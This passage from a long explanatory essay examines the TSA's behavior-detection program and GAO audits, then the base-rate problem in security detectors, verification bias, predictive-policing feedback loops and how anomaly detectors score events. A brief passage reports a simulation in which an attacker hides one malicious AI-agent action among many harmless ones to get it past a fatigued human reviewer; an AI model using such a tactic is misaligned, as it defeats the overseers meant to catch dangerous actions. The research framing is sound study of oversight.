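A smaller 2010 study of a similar program in another country shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Airport security was more likely to question passengers further if officers had picked them by behavior than if they had been picked at random. But the researchers noticed that the two groups looked different, and when they compared the behavior group with passengers who had similar physical attributes, the difference in questioning disappeared. According to GAO, they concluded that the first result owed more to profiling than to observing behavior. The sample was too small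 to show whether the same is true of SPOT, but the DHS study did not rule out that explanation.

### Which signs predicted trouble

The other part of the validation study looked at 247,630 SPOT referrals from 2006 to 2010 and 41 behavioral indicators. For each indicator and each outcome, the contractor calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the outcome among passengers who showed the sign ÷ odds among passengers who did not

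A ratio above 1 means that passengers who showed the indicator were more likely to have, say, a forged document. The study reported that 14 of the 41 indicators had a significant positive relation to at least one outcome and that the other 27 had no consistent relation to any.

GAO obtained the data and repeated the analysis. Using all the referrals at once, it found that 18 of the 41 indicators had a significant positive relation to at least one outcome. Twenty had a significant negative relation to at least one, meaning they were more common among referred passengers who turned out to be low-risk by that measure. Two indicators were positive for one outcome and negative for another, and five had no significant relation to any outcome. Chance alone would produce only about four indicators in each direction, so most of these relations were probably real patterns in the records.

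DHS said that GAO's auditors had used different statistical techniques, introduced errors and reached misleading conclusions. The two agencies disagreed over the contractor's decision to split the referrals into two random halves and analyze each separately. This guards against chance findings and is sensible when there is plenty of data. GAO answered that it had first reproduced the split analysis, then combined the halves because arrests and forged documents were so rare that splitting the sample hid real relationships.

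Both analyses also call for caution because they include only passengers who had already scored enough points for a search. Suppose yawning is uninformative, another sign is highly informative, and either is enough for a referral. Referred passengers who yawned are then mostly ordinary people, while those who did not yawn must have shown the other sign. Yawning will therefore seem to be a mark of innocence among referred passengers, even though it means nothing among passengers in the terminal as a whole. The 20 negative results therefore do not show that these signs identify harmless travelers, but they do suggest that the TSA gave the signs too many points compared with others on the list.

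GAO warned against relying on the results. The records came from the database that it had criticized in 2010, before the TSA improved it, and GAO had repeated the analysis only to check the contractor's work. It judged the data too unreliable to support the conclusion that the indicators "can or cannot" identify threats. Another weakness was that officers entered a passenger's behaviors after the incident, when they already knew what the search had found. An officer who has just found a forged passport may well remember more signs of fear than one who has found nothing. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 20 negative indicators as proof that SPOT was backward, or the 14 positive ones as proof that it worked.

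A committee of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals reviewed the validation study at a one-day meeting in February 2011. DHS later cited the committee's agreement that SPOT was much better than random screening. But the TSA considered the list of indicators, the data and the full final report too sensitive to show the members, and several felt this hampered their work. Some members wanted the contractor to drop certain results or move them to an appendix.

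An analysis of SPOT's return on investment, which the TSA completed in December 2012, still relied on the validation study as evidence that the officers were effective. It assumed annual losses of about $50 billion, the scale of the September 11 attacks, and concluded that the officers were an integral part of checkpoint screening. Another analysis that month recommended 584 more officers, at a cost of about $42 million a year.

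### Different officers, different results

A checklist cannot be valid if its result depends on which officer uses it. If one officer scores a passenger above the threshold and another scores the same passenger below it, at least one of them is wrong. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed at four airports, 21 said that their colleagues could interpret certain behaviors differently. TSA headquarters agreed that some of the definitions were subjective.

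The auditors then counted referrals by 2,199 officers at 49 airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. The average officer sent 1.6 passengers to be searched per 160 hours of SPOT work (about four weeks) and referred someone to the police about once every 20 weeks. Individual officers' search referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours. At least 76 officers took no part in any referral during the two years.

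The airport explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors measured. Officers' characteristics, such as experience, race, education and performance scores, together explained about 3%. Differences in passenger numbers did not fully account for the gaps between airports. TSA officials suggested that the mix of passengers, the airlines or the responsiveness of local police might explain the rest, but they could not supply data for the right years.

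The officials may have been partly right. An airport with many smugglers should have more referrals than one with few, and an officer who worked only a short time can have an extreme rate by chance. So the range from 0 to 26 does not prove that officers disagreed about the same behavior, though we would expect such a range if they did. The rules required officers to compare passengers with local conditions but left them to judge what those conditions were. Two teams with different ideas of a normal passenger would refer passengers at different rates even if they watched the same people.

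Comparing several officers' scores for the same footage would have shown whether they interpreted the signs consistently. DHS's original research plan, as GAO described it in 2010, included comparing officers' scores with experts' scores for the same passengers. By late 2013 the TSA had still not demonstrated that officers were consistent, and it planned a study of their agreement for 2014. The contractor had wanted to work with officers on clearer definitions before starting the validation study, but the TSA went ahead without that step.

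The TSA had similar trouble with a related program called Assessor, which it began testing in August 2011. Specially trained officers interviewed every passenger at a checkpoint, somewhat as El Al does. In its own January 2012 report, the TSA found that the officers confused Assessor's indicators with SPOT's and applied them inconsistently. It also warned that many of the indicators were ambiguous enough to allow profiling.

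### What the referrals led to

Officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals over the two years. About 8,700 of these led to a call to the police, and 365 led to an arrest, which is 4% of the calls and 0.6% of the referrals. The share of police calls that ended in an arrest ranged from 0 to 17% across airports.

The database offered six reasons for arrest, none of them terrorism: forged documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". Officials said in February 2013 that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 SPOT referrals to other agencies to look for possible ties to terrorism, but could not document the number. They provided three reports from 2011, all about passengers carrying between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash. The police had interviewed these passengers and let them fly. According to GAO, officials said that other agencies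 rarely, if ever, told them how such investigations ended.

Neither the TSA nor its critics could show whether SPOT had ever found a terrorist. However, about 99.4% of the people whom officers singled out for a search were not arrested, even though an arrest for any reason counted.

A May 2013 audit by the DHS Inspector General found, according to GAO's summary, that the TSA could not accurately assess SPOT's effectiveness or progress because it had not developed performance measures. The TSA responded with a draft plan, and the final version listed 40 measures. By June 2013 it had collected some information on 18 of them. It did not yet know how many passengers its officers observed properly or how fatigue affected the officers, and it expected to need at least three more years before it could report on effectiveness.

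### The department's defense

GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding for behavior detection until it had valid evidence that the indicators could identify dangerous passengers. DHS rejected the recommendation.

It argued that the published research, mostly on minor lies in laboratories, was too unrealistic to apply to airports. The auditors replied that the research they had reviewed included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. That is correct, and the studies of highly motivated liars did not find them easier to detect. But the objection is partly right, because these cases still concern past crimes. The laboratory research therefore cannot fully settle whether SPOT works, which is a reason to test it properly at airports but not evidence that it works.

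DHS also said it had supportive research that it could not publish for security reasons. GAO had asked for this material and reviewed what it received, including a classified literature survey, but did not change its conclusion. DHS also quoted the review by Davis and colleagues at RAND, which had found value in behavioral indicators. GAO pointed out that RAND had considered a much broader set of indicators, including mobile phone data and online activity, and had said it could not judge SPOT because too little information about the program was public.

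Another complaint was that the audit had ignored verbal cues, although much of an officer's work was talking to passengers. The auditors answered that these conversations took place after an officer had selected someone. This was their weakest reply, because their own descriptions of SPOT have officers chatting with people in line before any referral, partly to see whether a sign had an innocent explanation. Speech carries more information about deception than posture or gaze, so these chats may have made the program somewhat better than the research on silent observation would suggest, though nobody measured whether they did.

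DHS then defended behavior detection as one layer of a larger security system. The TSA counted 20 layers, from intelligence work to locked cockpit doors, and DHS warned that disrupting one could weaken the others. GAO replied that the TSA had never measured what behavior detection added to the rest, and that the agency had removed other equipment from checkpoints when it proved unnecessary or ineffective. An imperfect layer is worth having if it catches a few attackers whom the others miss, but the same argument would support any layer, including random searches, so it cannot show that this one was worth about $200 million a year.

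DHS replied that SPOT was meant to identify people who showed simple emotions such as fear and stress and send them for a closer look, not to identify liars or terrorists. The National Research Council had found that the science was strongest for these emotions. But GAO noted that DHS had mentioned suicide attacks in the same letter, and that under the TSA's strategic plan, behavior detection work "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

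Even if DHS was right that officers could reliably recognize fear, the program would still have needed evidence that frightened passengers are more dangerous than calm ones, or at least more likely to be carrying something dangerous. The council's finding could not provide that evidence, because it concerned only how well behavior reveals emotions such as fear.

### From 94 signs to 36

Congress responded to the audit in March 2015 by withholding $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA submitted a report that August and cut its list from 94 indicators to 36. The new list still included the way a person swallows and how wide open the eyes are.

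By April 2017 the TSA had given the auditors 178 sources in support of the new list. GAO accepted a source as valid evidence if it was original research, met the usual standards for research and applied to the particular indicator. Only 3 of the 178 passed. Of the rest:

- 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites.
- 21 were reviews, books and other publications that presented no original data.
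- 5 were original studies that fell short of research standards.
- 12 were sound studies that did not support the indicators for which the TSA had cited them.

The three remaining sources supported 8 of the 36 indicators, seven of them with a single source each. This does not prove that the other 28 are useless, because GAO checked the TSA's evidence and did not test the indicators on passengers. Even when a good study supports an indicator, officers may not be able to spot the sign in a crowded line, and the sign may not pick out attackers there. But the TSA had run the program for a decade and had a strong financial reason to find good evidence, so the lack of support for most of the indicators counts against them.

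In September 2017 GAO compared six of the TSA's security measures. The TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger prescreening, checkpoint screening, baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behavior detection or the air marshals who travel on some flights.

By then the program was already shrinking. The number of officers had fallen from about 3,100 to 2,600 after the 2013 audit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. TSA officials said the audit was one of several reasons for the cuts. BuzzFeed's *tsa under fire* reported about 2,400 officers in 2017, with a budget of $186 million. The TSA ended the separate program during fiscal year 2017 and later abolished the position of behavior detection officer. According to GAO, it moved about 2,660 people into ordinary passenger screening.

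The TSA kept using the technique after the program ended. In August 2017, a month after the auditors rejected most of its evidence, the agency began training ordinary screeners in the 36 indicators under the name Optimized Behavior Detection. HSToday reported from testimony to Congress in 2019 that the TSA had trained 2,541 of its roughly 43,000 screeners, at 117 airports, by January of that year. Those screeners could still send passengers for extra screening for showing signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA does not appear to have published a test showing that the shorter list works. Nor does it appear to have published a later count of trained screeners, so it is unclear how widely the technique was still used in 2025 and 2026.

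## Why rare threats produce mostly false alarms and misleading hits

Even if solid evidence had supported every sign, the checklist would have flagged mostly harmless passengers, because hardly any passenger plans an attack. Any detector of rare threats has this problem. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, depends on how common threats are as well as on how well it separates them from harmless cases.

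### From base rate to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Of all the cases it screens, the detector correctly flags a share *b* × *d* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*. So:

precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a company's network handles 10 million sessions a year, each running from login to logout, and 100 of them are hostile. A detector flags 90% of the hostile sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 90 hostile sessions but also flags 99,999 harmless ones. Of the 100,089 alerts, about one in 1,100 is real, a precision of 0.09%.

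Catching all 100 hostile sessions would raise precision to only 0.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would roughly double precision. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only 90 harmless sessions in the year, a false positive rate of about 9 in a million.

If one session in 100 were hostile, the same detector would have a precision of 48%. A researcher who tests a detector on data where attacks are common can therefore report a much higher precision than operators will get in practice.

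The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (*d* ÷ *f*)

The last term is the likelihood ratio. For this detector it is 90, which is very high, but the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 1,111. The people who judged lies in Bond and DePaulo's studies had a ratio of about 1.2. At the same base rate, a flag from an officer that accurate would raise a passenger's chance of being an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 1.2 in 100,000.

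False alarms also add up for each person. An employee who logs in once every working day has about 250 sessions a year. If each session independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 92% chance of at least one that year. An employee with unusual habits would have many more false alarms.

### Axelsson's calculation

People often overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of its effect on computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

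Axelsson imagines a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day and ten records for each, so 20 records in a million are hostile. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every hostile record, and 58% are real if it catches 70% of them. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even when the detector misses nothing. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms.

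He compared this standard with the few published tests he could find. The anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to the standard, though he doubted that their results would be as good outside the tests. For the systems that fell short, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 alarms would have been real.

Even then, the comparison rested on little evidence, because Axelsson had only one study of anomaly detectors and his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess. The result also depends on how many records each intrusion leaves traces in. An intruder who has stolen a password may leave traces in hundreds, which gives the detector more chances to catch him than the ten Axelsson assumed. Axelsson wrote that proving detectors could not meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

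The arithmetic remains more relevant than the survey of products. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists the base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue. It cites a measurement at one company-style security center, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

### Does the first filter need to be precise?

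Defenders of these systems can reply that low precision is fine in a first filter if somebody checks what it flags, and the costs may well support them. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that rate, checking the 100,089 alerts in the example would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. At $60 an hour, the company would pay about $5,600 for each hostile session it finds. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. Even if only one hostile session in a hundred would have led to such a breach, checking the alerts would save several times what it costs.

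This is a good argument, but it holds only if the analyst recognizes the real threat when it finally appears and the check places little burden on harmless people. A five-minute look at a log may not burden an employee at all, unlike a roadside search such as the one Alek Schott went through.

A second test can also improve precision before anyone acts. If it draws on independent evidence, its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds again:

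odds after both = odds before × (*d*₁ ÷ *f*₁) × (*d*₂ ÷ *f*₂)

Suppose each test catches 90% of the hostile sessions that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the last row of the table, the second test instead flags half of the harmless sessions that the first one flagged.

| Sessions remaining | Hostile | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
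| After one test | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| After two independent tests | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| After three independent tests | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| After two tests with a shared weakness | 81 | 50,000 | 0.16% |

Three independent tests make a nearly useless alert fairly reliable, but they raise the number of missed sessions from 10 to 27. Independence is also hard to achieve when every test measures deviation. An accountant who works until 3 a.m. at the end of the quarter may set off one detector with her login time, another with the number of files she opens and a third with the size of her report, all for the same harmless reason. In the last row of the table, the second test multiplies the odds by only 1.8, even though its detection rate of 90% and false alarm rate of 1% over all sessions may look as good as before.

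A useful second test therefore uses different information from the first. A manager can confirm that the accounts were due, and a bag search can check for a weapon rather than another sign of nerves. Waiting for more alarms may not help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting time as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense if a real intruder soon reveals himself, but the accountant will keep setting off alarms until the quarter's accounts are finished.

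When a person serves as the second test, their mistakes also affect the system's accuracy. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system in which analysts review alerts. When the analysts had little time for review, the system caught 97.1% of attacks but raised false alarms on 12.6% of harmless cases. With time to review every alert, they cut false alarms to 0.7%, but detection fell to 88.5% because the model assumes that an analyst recognizes only nine in ten real attacks.

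### How a worthless detector can look good

Operators usually judge a detector by what searches turn up, which is misleading if officers search some people more carefully than others. Suppose officers flag 1,000 travelers and pick another 1,000 at random, and 100 people in each group carry contraband. The flag is worthless, since contraband is equally common in both groups. But the officers search the flagged travelers thoroughly and catch 80 of the 100 carriers, while they give the others a quick pat-down and catch only 20. The flag therefore seems four times as good as random selection.

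In general:

apparent advantage = true advantage × (share found on flagged people ÷ share found on others)

Here the true advantage is 1, so the searching accounts for the entire factor of 4. This can happen without any cheating. In the government's validation study of the airport checklist, for instance, officers knew which passengers had been picked at random.

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets that appeared half the time or 1% of the time. The searchers missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and TSA officers are also susceptible to this effect, and that it is hard to reduce.

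*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were much more willing to conclude that nothing was there, but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from other objects. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be somewhat inflated. Participants searched images rather than people, and the researchers varied how often targets appeared. Still, an officer who expects to find nothing on a random traveler probably also stops looking sooner.

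The bias is worse when nobody searches the unflagged cases at all. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 100 attacks and investigators check only the alerts. They confirm those 50 and miss the rest, so the detection rate appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal study to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

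### Counting the wrong success

Counting a proxy, such as rule violations, instead of real threats can make a detector look even better. Suppose 2% of the 10 million sessions break a company rule, perhaps because an employee installed an unapproved program. A detector that flags 100,000 sessions at random will find about 2,000 violations and one hostile session. Its operator can truthfully report about 2,000 confirmed violations, even though the detector does no better than chance.

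Policy violations are so much more common than intrusions that using them as a surrogate hides the base-rate problem. It also changes what counts as a good detector. If the operator adjusts the threshold and indicators to find more violations, the detector may become very good at finding unapproved programs. Whether it also finds more intruders depends on whether they behave like employees who install such programs, which the count of violations doesn't measure. Using arrests at airports as a surrogate poses the same difficulty.

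A surrogate can still be useful if someone has measured its link to the real outcome. Failed logins, for example, are a reasonable surrogate for password guessing because wrong guesses cause them directly. The link between an old warrant and a plan to attack an airplane is much less obvious.

### When hits become training data

These errors mislead the people who evaluate the detector. If developers also train the next version on the hits, the errors change what it flags, because the training data reflects where people searched as well as where the threats were.

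Research on predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, explains how this happens. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which builds on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, models two neighborhoods as red and black balls in an urn. Each day, someone draws a ball, sends the only police officer to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. The mix of colors serves as the estimate of where crime happens.

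If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the mix can settle almost anywhere, depending on the starting balls and luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all his time in the second neighborhood, although a proportional split would give it about 52%. The reason lies in the probability that the next recorded crime comes from neighborhood A:

P(next record from A) = *n*ₐλₐ ÷ (*n*ₐλₐ + *n*ᵦλᵦ)

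The crime rates are λₐ and λᵦ, and the numbers of balls, which reflect earlier visits, are *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ. Each crime rate is multiplied by the corresponding number of balls. A neighborhood with slightly more crime gets more records, which bring more visits and still more records.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with drug data from two neighborhoods in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the first neighborhood, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Residents can report crimes regardless of where the police are, so including their reports reduced the error, but it didn't remove it.

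They correct for this by discarding records in proportion to how often the police visit. If officers spend 90 days in one neighborhood and 10 in another with the same crime rate, they find nine times as many crimes in the first. Keeping 10% of the first neighborhood's records and 90% of the second's makes the counts equal. In the simulations, this brought each neighborhood's share of patrols close to its share of crime. However, the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. It corrects for how often officers search, but if they search one group four times as thoroughly as another, the bias remains.

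Predictive policing borrowed one of its models from the study of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Haskins's explanation that the model suits earthquakes better because "you have seismographs everywhere". Much unreported crime goes unrecorded because police are not everywhere.

Newer work suggests that this feedback loop is common but its direction varies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Feedback distorted both the predictive software PredPol and traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average over the period, although its bias grew faster. Training it on aggravated assaults shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods, while training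 it on all recorded crimes mostly shifted them toward White ones. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, so its effect in one city or with one kind of crime is a poor guide to its effect in others.

Computer scientists call the general problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes people can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether he would have returned to court on his own.

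Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on such data can lead a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Their proof uses a tiny example, which can be restated in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay, but 90% of them have one trait and 10% have another. The lender starts with a slight preference for the smaller group, lends only to them and sees that they all repay. Retraining on these loans strengthens the preference to the maximum, and the lender never discovers that the other 90% would have repaid too. Similarly, a security team that investigates only flagged sessions keeps confirming that one kind of session is dangerous and never checks the rest.

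The same paper proposes keeping the unchecked cases in the training data and assigning each a range of possible outcomes, so that the model must account for the worst one. In lending simulations, this worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome. But the method requires some prior knowledge of how likely each outcome is, which is scarce for rare attacks.

Anomaly detectors can have this problem too, even though they often train on unlabeled activity. If an operator updates the baseline with everything the detector did not flag, every missed attack becomes part of normal behavior. Axelsson warned that an attacker could exploit this to make his activity look ordinary.

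### What false alarms do to the reviewer

The case for an imprecise first filter assumed that an analyst would recognize the one real alert among 1,100. Because real alerts are so rare, the analyst is likely to dismiss them too readily. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

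*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were real, then tested both on a set in which 32% were real. The group trained with fewer real threats caught fewer threats in the test and raised more false alarms. Excessive caution can't explain both errors. That group may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looks like. This explanation would apply even more strongly to an analyst for whom only one alert in a thousand is real.

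Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts also cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity or relying too heavily on the scores their tools assign, all of which can leave gaps for a skilled attacker. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules based on proxies caused significantly more unnecessary work than rules without them, and that one security center could reduce its workload by designing its rules better, without losing coverage.

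Reviewers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files, have a similar problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can make review reflexive long before anything visibly goes wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of the actions.

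Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows what tiredness could do but not how fast real reviewers tire. In the simulation, an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of approval. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

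## What a learned anomaly detector measures

The calculations so far took the detection rate as given, but people who build anomaly detectors seldom know it because they have few or no recorded attacks to test them on. Their software learns a baseline from ordinary activity and scores how badly each new observation fits it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) traces most of the methods to a few ideas about what a bad fit is.

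### How the main methods score an observation

A density model estimates how common each kind of observation is in ordinary activity and gives rare ones high scores:

*s*(*x*) = −log *p*(*x* | harmless)

For separate events, such as logins, *p*(*x* | harmless) is the probability of *x* when the activity is harmless. For a measurement that can take any value, such as file size, it is a density, or probability per unit of size. The simplest density model fits a bell curve and scores *x* by how many standard deviations it lies from the average. With several measurements, the model can also account for how they vary together. If an employee opens many files on days when she sends many emails, a day with many files and few emails gets a high score, even if neither number is unusual by itself. More flexible models put a small bump at each training example and add up the bumps, or use a neural network.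 The bump method works well for a few measurements, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Its score is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

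An autoencoder must compress its input, because a network with room to copy everything would rebuild attacks as well as ordinary work. If employees open about two files in every folder they visit, an autoencoder can store one number per session and rebuild "40 folders, 80 files" from it almost perfectly. It cannot do this for a session with 40 folders and 800 files, so that session gets a large error. But a simple autoencoder that has learned the two-to-one pattern would also rebuild a session with 4,000 folders and 8,000 files and give it an anomaly score near zero, while a density model would give the same session a very high score.

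An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an observation from the rest. In the standard method, which *RIFT* (2026) sets out before proposing a variant, the software takes a random sample of the data, picks one measurement at random and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It then splits each part again, until every observation is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a maximum depth. Take five employees who downloaded 10, 11, 12, 13 and 500 files. The first cut has a 99% chance of falling between 13 and 500, which isolates the heavy downloader immediately, while the other four need more cuts. The score combines the results of many such trees:

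*s*(*x*) = 2^(−*h* ÷ *c*)

Here *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate *x*, and *c* is the average expected for a sample of that size. The score lies between 0 and 1. An observation that takes exactly the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, which *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) mentions as a possible threshold.

One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data. In the simplest version, the boundary is the smallest ball that contains all but a few of the training examples. The score is the distance from the center, and anything beyond the radius is an anomaly. A huge ball would never cause a false alarm, but it would also contain most attacks. Many one-class methods transform the data first, so the boundary can have a more complicated shape in the original measurements. One-class methods can work with fewer examples than a density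 model because they need to learn only a boundary, not the frequency of every possible observation.

These methods need only mostly normal data, although Ruff and colleagues note that adding a few known attacks can improve detection considerably. The threshold *t* comes from the same data. An operator willing to flag 0.1% of harmless sessions can score 10,000 ordinary ones and set *t* so that ten of them exceed it. That fixes the false positive rate, as long as future sessions resemble the sample, but it leaves the detection rate unknown. Two detectors with thresholds set this way would raise the same number of alerts on ordinary data, even if one caught 90% of attacks and the other caught 0.1%.

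### The missing half of the comparison

If the operator knew how attackers behave, he could compare how common an observation is in hostile and in harmless activity:

Λ(*x*) = *p*(*x* | hostile) ÷ *p*(*x* | harmless)

This is the likelihood ratio again, now for everything the system records about an event. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that flagging the observations with the highest ratios gives the highest detection rate possible at any chosen false positive rate. A density model's anomaly score uses only the bottom half of the ratio, as taking logarithms makes clear:

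log Λ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* | hostile) + *s*(*x*)

The anomaly score therefore ranks observations correctly if *p*(*x* | hostile) is the same for every *x*, that is, if attackers are equally likely to do anything. A weaker condition is enough: acts that are equally common among harmless people must also be equally common among attackers, and the rarer an act is among harmless people, the stronger the evidence of an attacker it must be. Attackers have no reason to satisfy either condition, because they choose acts that get them data, money or control of a machine. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known methods, including the bump method and a common one-class method, rely on the assumption that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible observations, and that papers often leave this assumption unstated.

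An invented example with three acts shows how badly the two rankings can disagree:

| Act | Share of harmless activity | Share of hostile activity | Anomaly score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login from a new country | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Mass copying of files | 5% | 29.9% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine file access | 94.9% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.7 |

The login from a new country is the rarest act and gets by far the highest anomaly score. But it is equally common in harmless and hostile activity, so it doesn't change the odds of an attack. Mass copying is 50 times as common as that login in harmless activity, yet it multiplies the odds of an attack by six.

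With a threshold of 2, the detector flags both acts, which make up 30% of hostile activity and 5.1% of harmless activity. An operator with too many false alarms would normally raise the threshold, expecting the remaining alerts to be more likely to be hostile. At a threshold of 5, the detector flags only the logins, which make up 0.1% of hostile activity and 0.1% of harmless activity, so it does no better than picking acts at random. If the operator instead checked a random 2% of the mass copying, he would catch six times as much hostile activity with the same number of false alarms.

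If attackers spread themselves evenly over the three acts instead, the likelihood ratios would be 333, 6.7 and 0.35, and the anomaly score would rank the acts correctly. Harmless behavior is identical in both cases, so the operator can't use data about it to work out which case he is in, however much he collects. Real intruders may well log in from new countries more often than employees do, which would make such a login useful evidence, but the operator can learn this only from intrusions or from reasoning about how intruders work.

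*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes the same argument about software meant to detect inputs from outside its training distribution. One of its examples, which uses two bell curves, can be restated in terms of data theft. Let *x* be the amount of data an employee's account sends out in a day, in standard deviations from its average. On harmless days *x* centers on 0, and on days when someone is stealing data it centers on 2. A perfect model of the harmless days gives *x* = 2 and *x* = −2 the same score, because both are equally far from normal. Yet the likelihood ratio of theft to harmless activity is 7.4 for the day with unusually heavy traffic and 0.0025 for the day with unusually light traffic.

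The software would detect theft better with an inaccurate model. If it put the harmless average far below zero, it would rank the days from least to most data sent, which is the right order. It would then score a day of theft above a harmless day 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the accurate model. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data: the worse a density model of image features fit its training images, the better it picked out foreign ones. A company can avoid the problem in the example by flagging only heavy traffic, but that rule relies on knowing that thieves tend to send more data.

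### The same event in a different log

How rare an act is also depends on how the log describes it. Suppose the company starts recording where each mass copy goes, and there are 60 equally common destinations. Copying to any one of them makes up 0.083% of harmless activity, less than the 0.1% for logins from a new country. Mass copying now gets the highest anomaly score, although nobody's behavior has changed. If hostile copying is also spread evenly over the 60 destinations, the likelihood ratio for each is still 6.0, because its numerator and denominator are both divided by 60.

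Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a general version of this for measurements that can take any value. If a reversible function *f* converts *x* into a new measurement *z*, the density changes as follows:

*p*(*z*) = *p*(*x*) ÷ |*f*′(*x*)|

The slope *f*′(*x*) is how much the conversion stretches the scale near *x*, and stretching spreads the same probability more thinly. Suppose the density of upload sizes is 0.02 per megabyte at 1 megabyte and 0.0001 at 1,000 megabytes. The large upload is then more anomalous, because its density is 200 times lower. If the log instead stores the base-10 logarithm of the size, which can be converted back without losing any information, the densities become 0.046 and 0.23, and the small upload is more anomalous.

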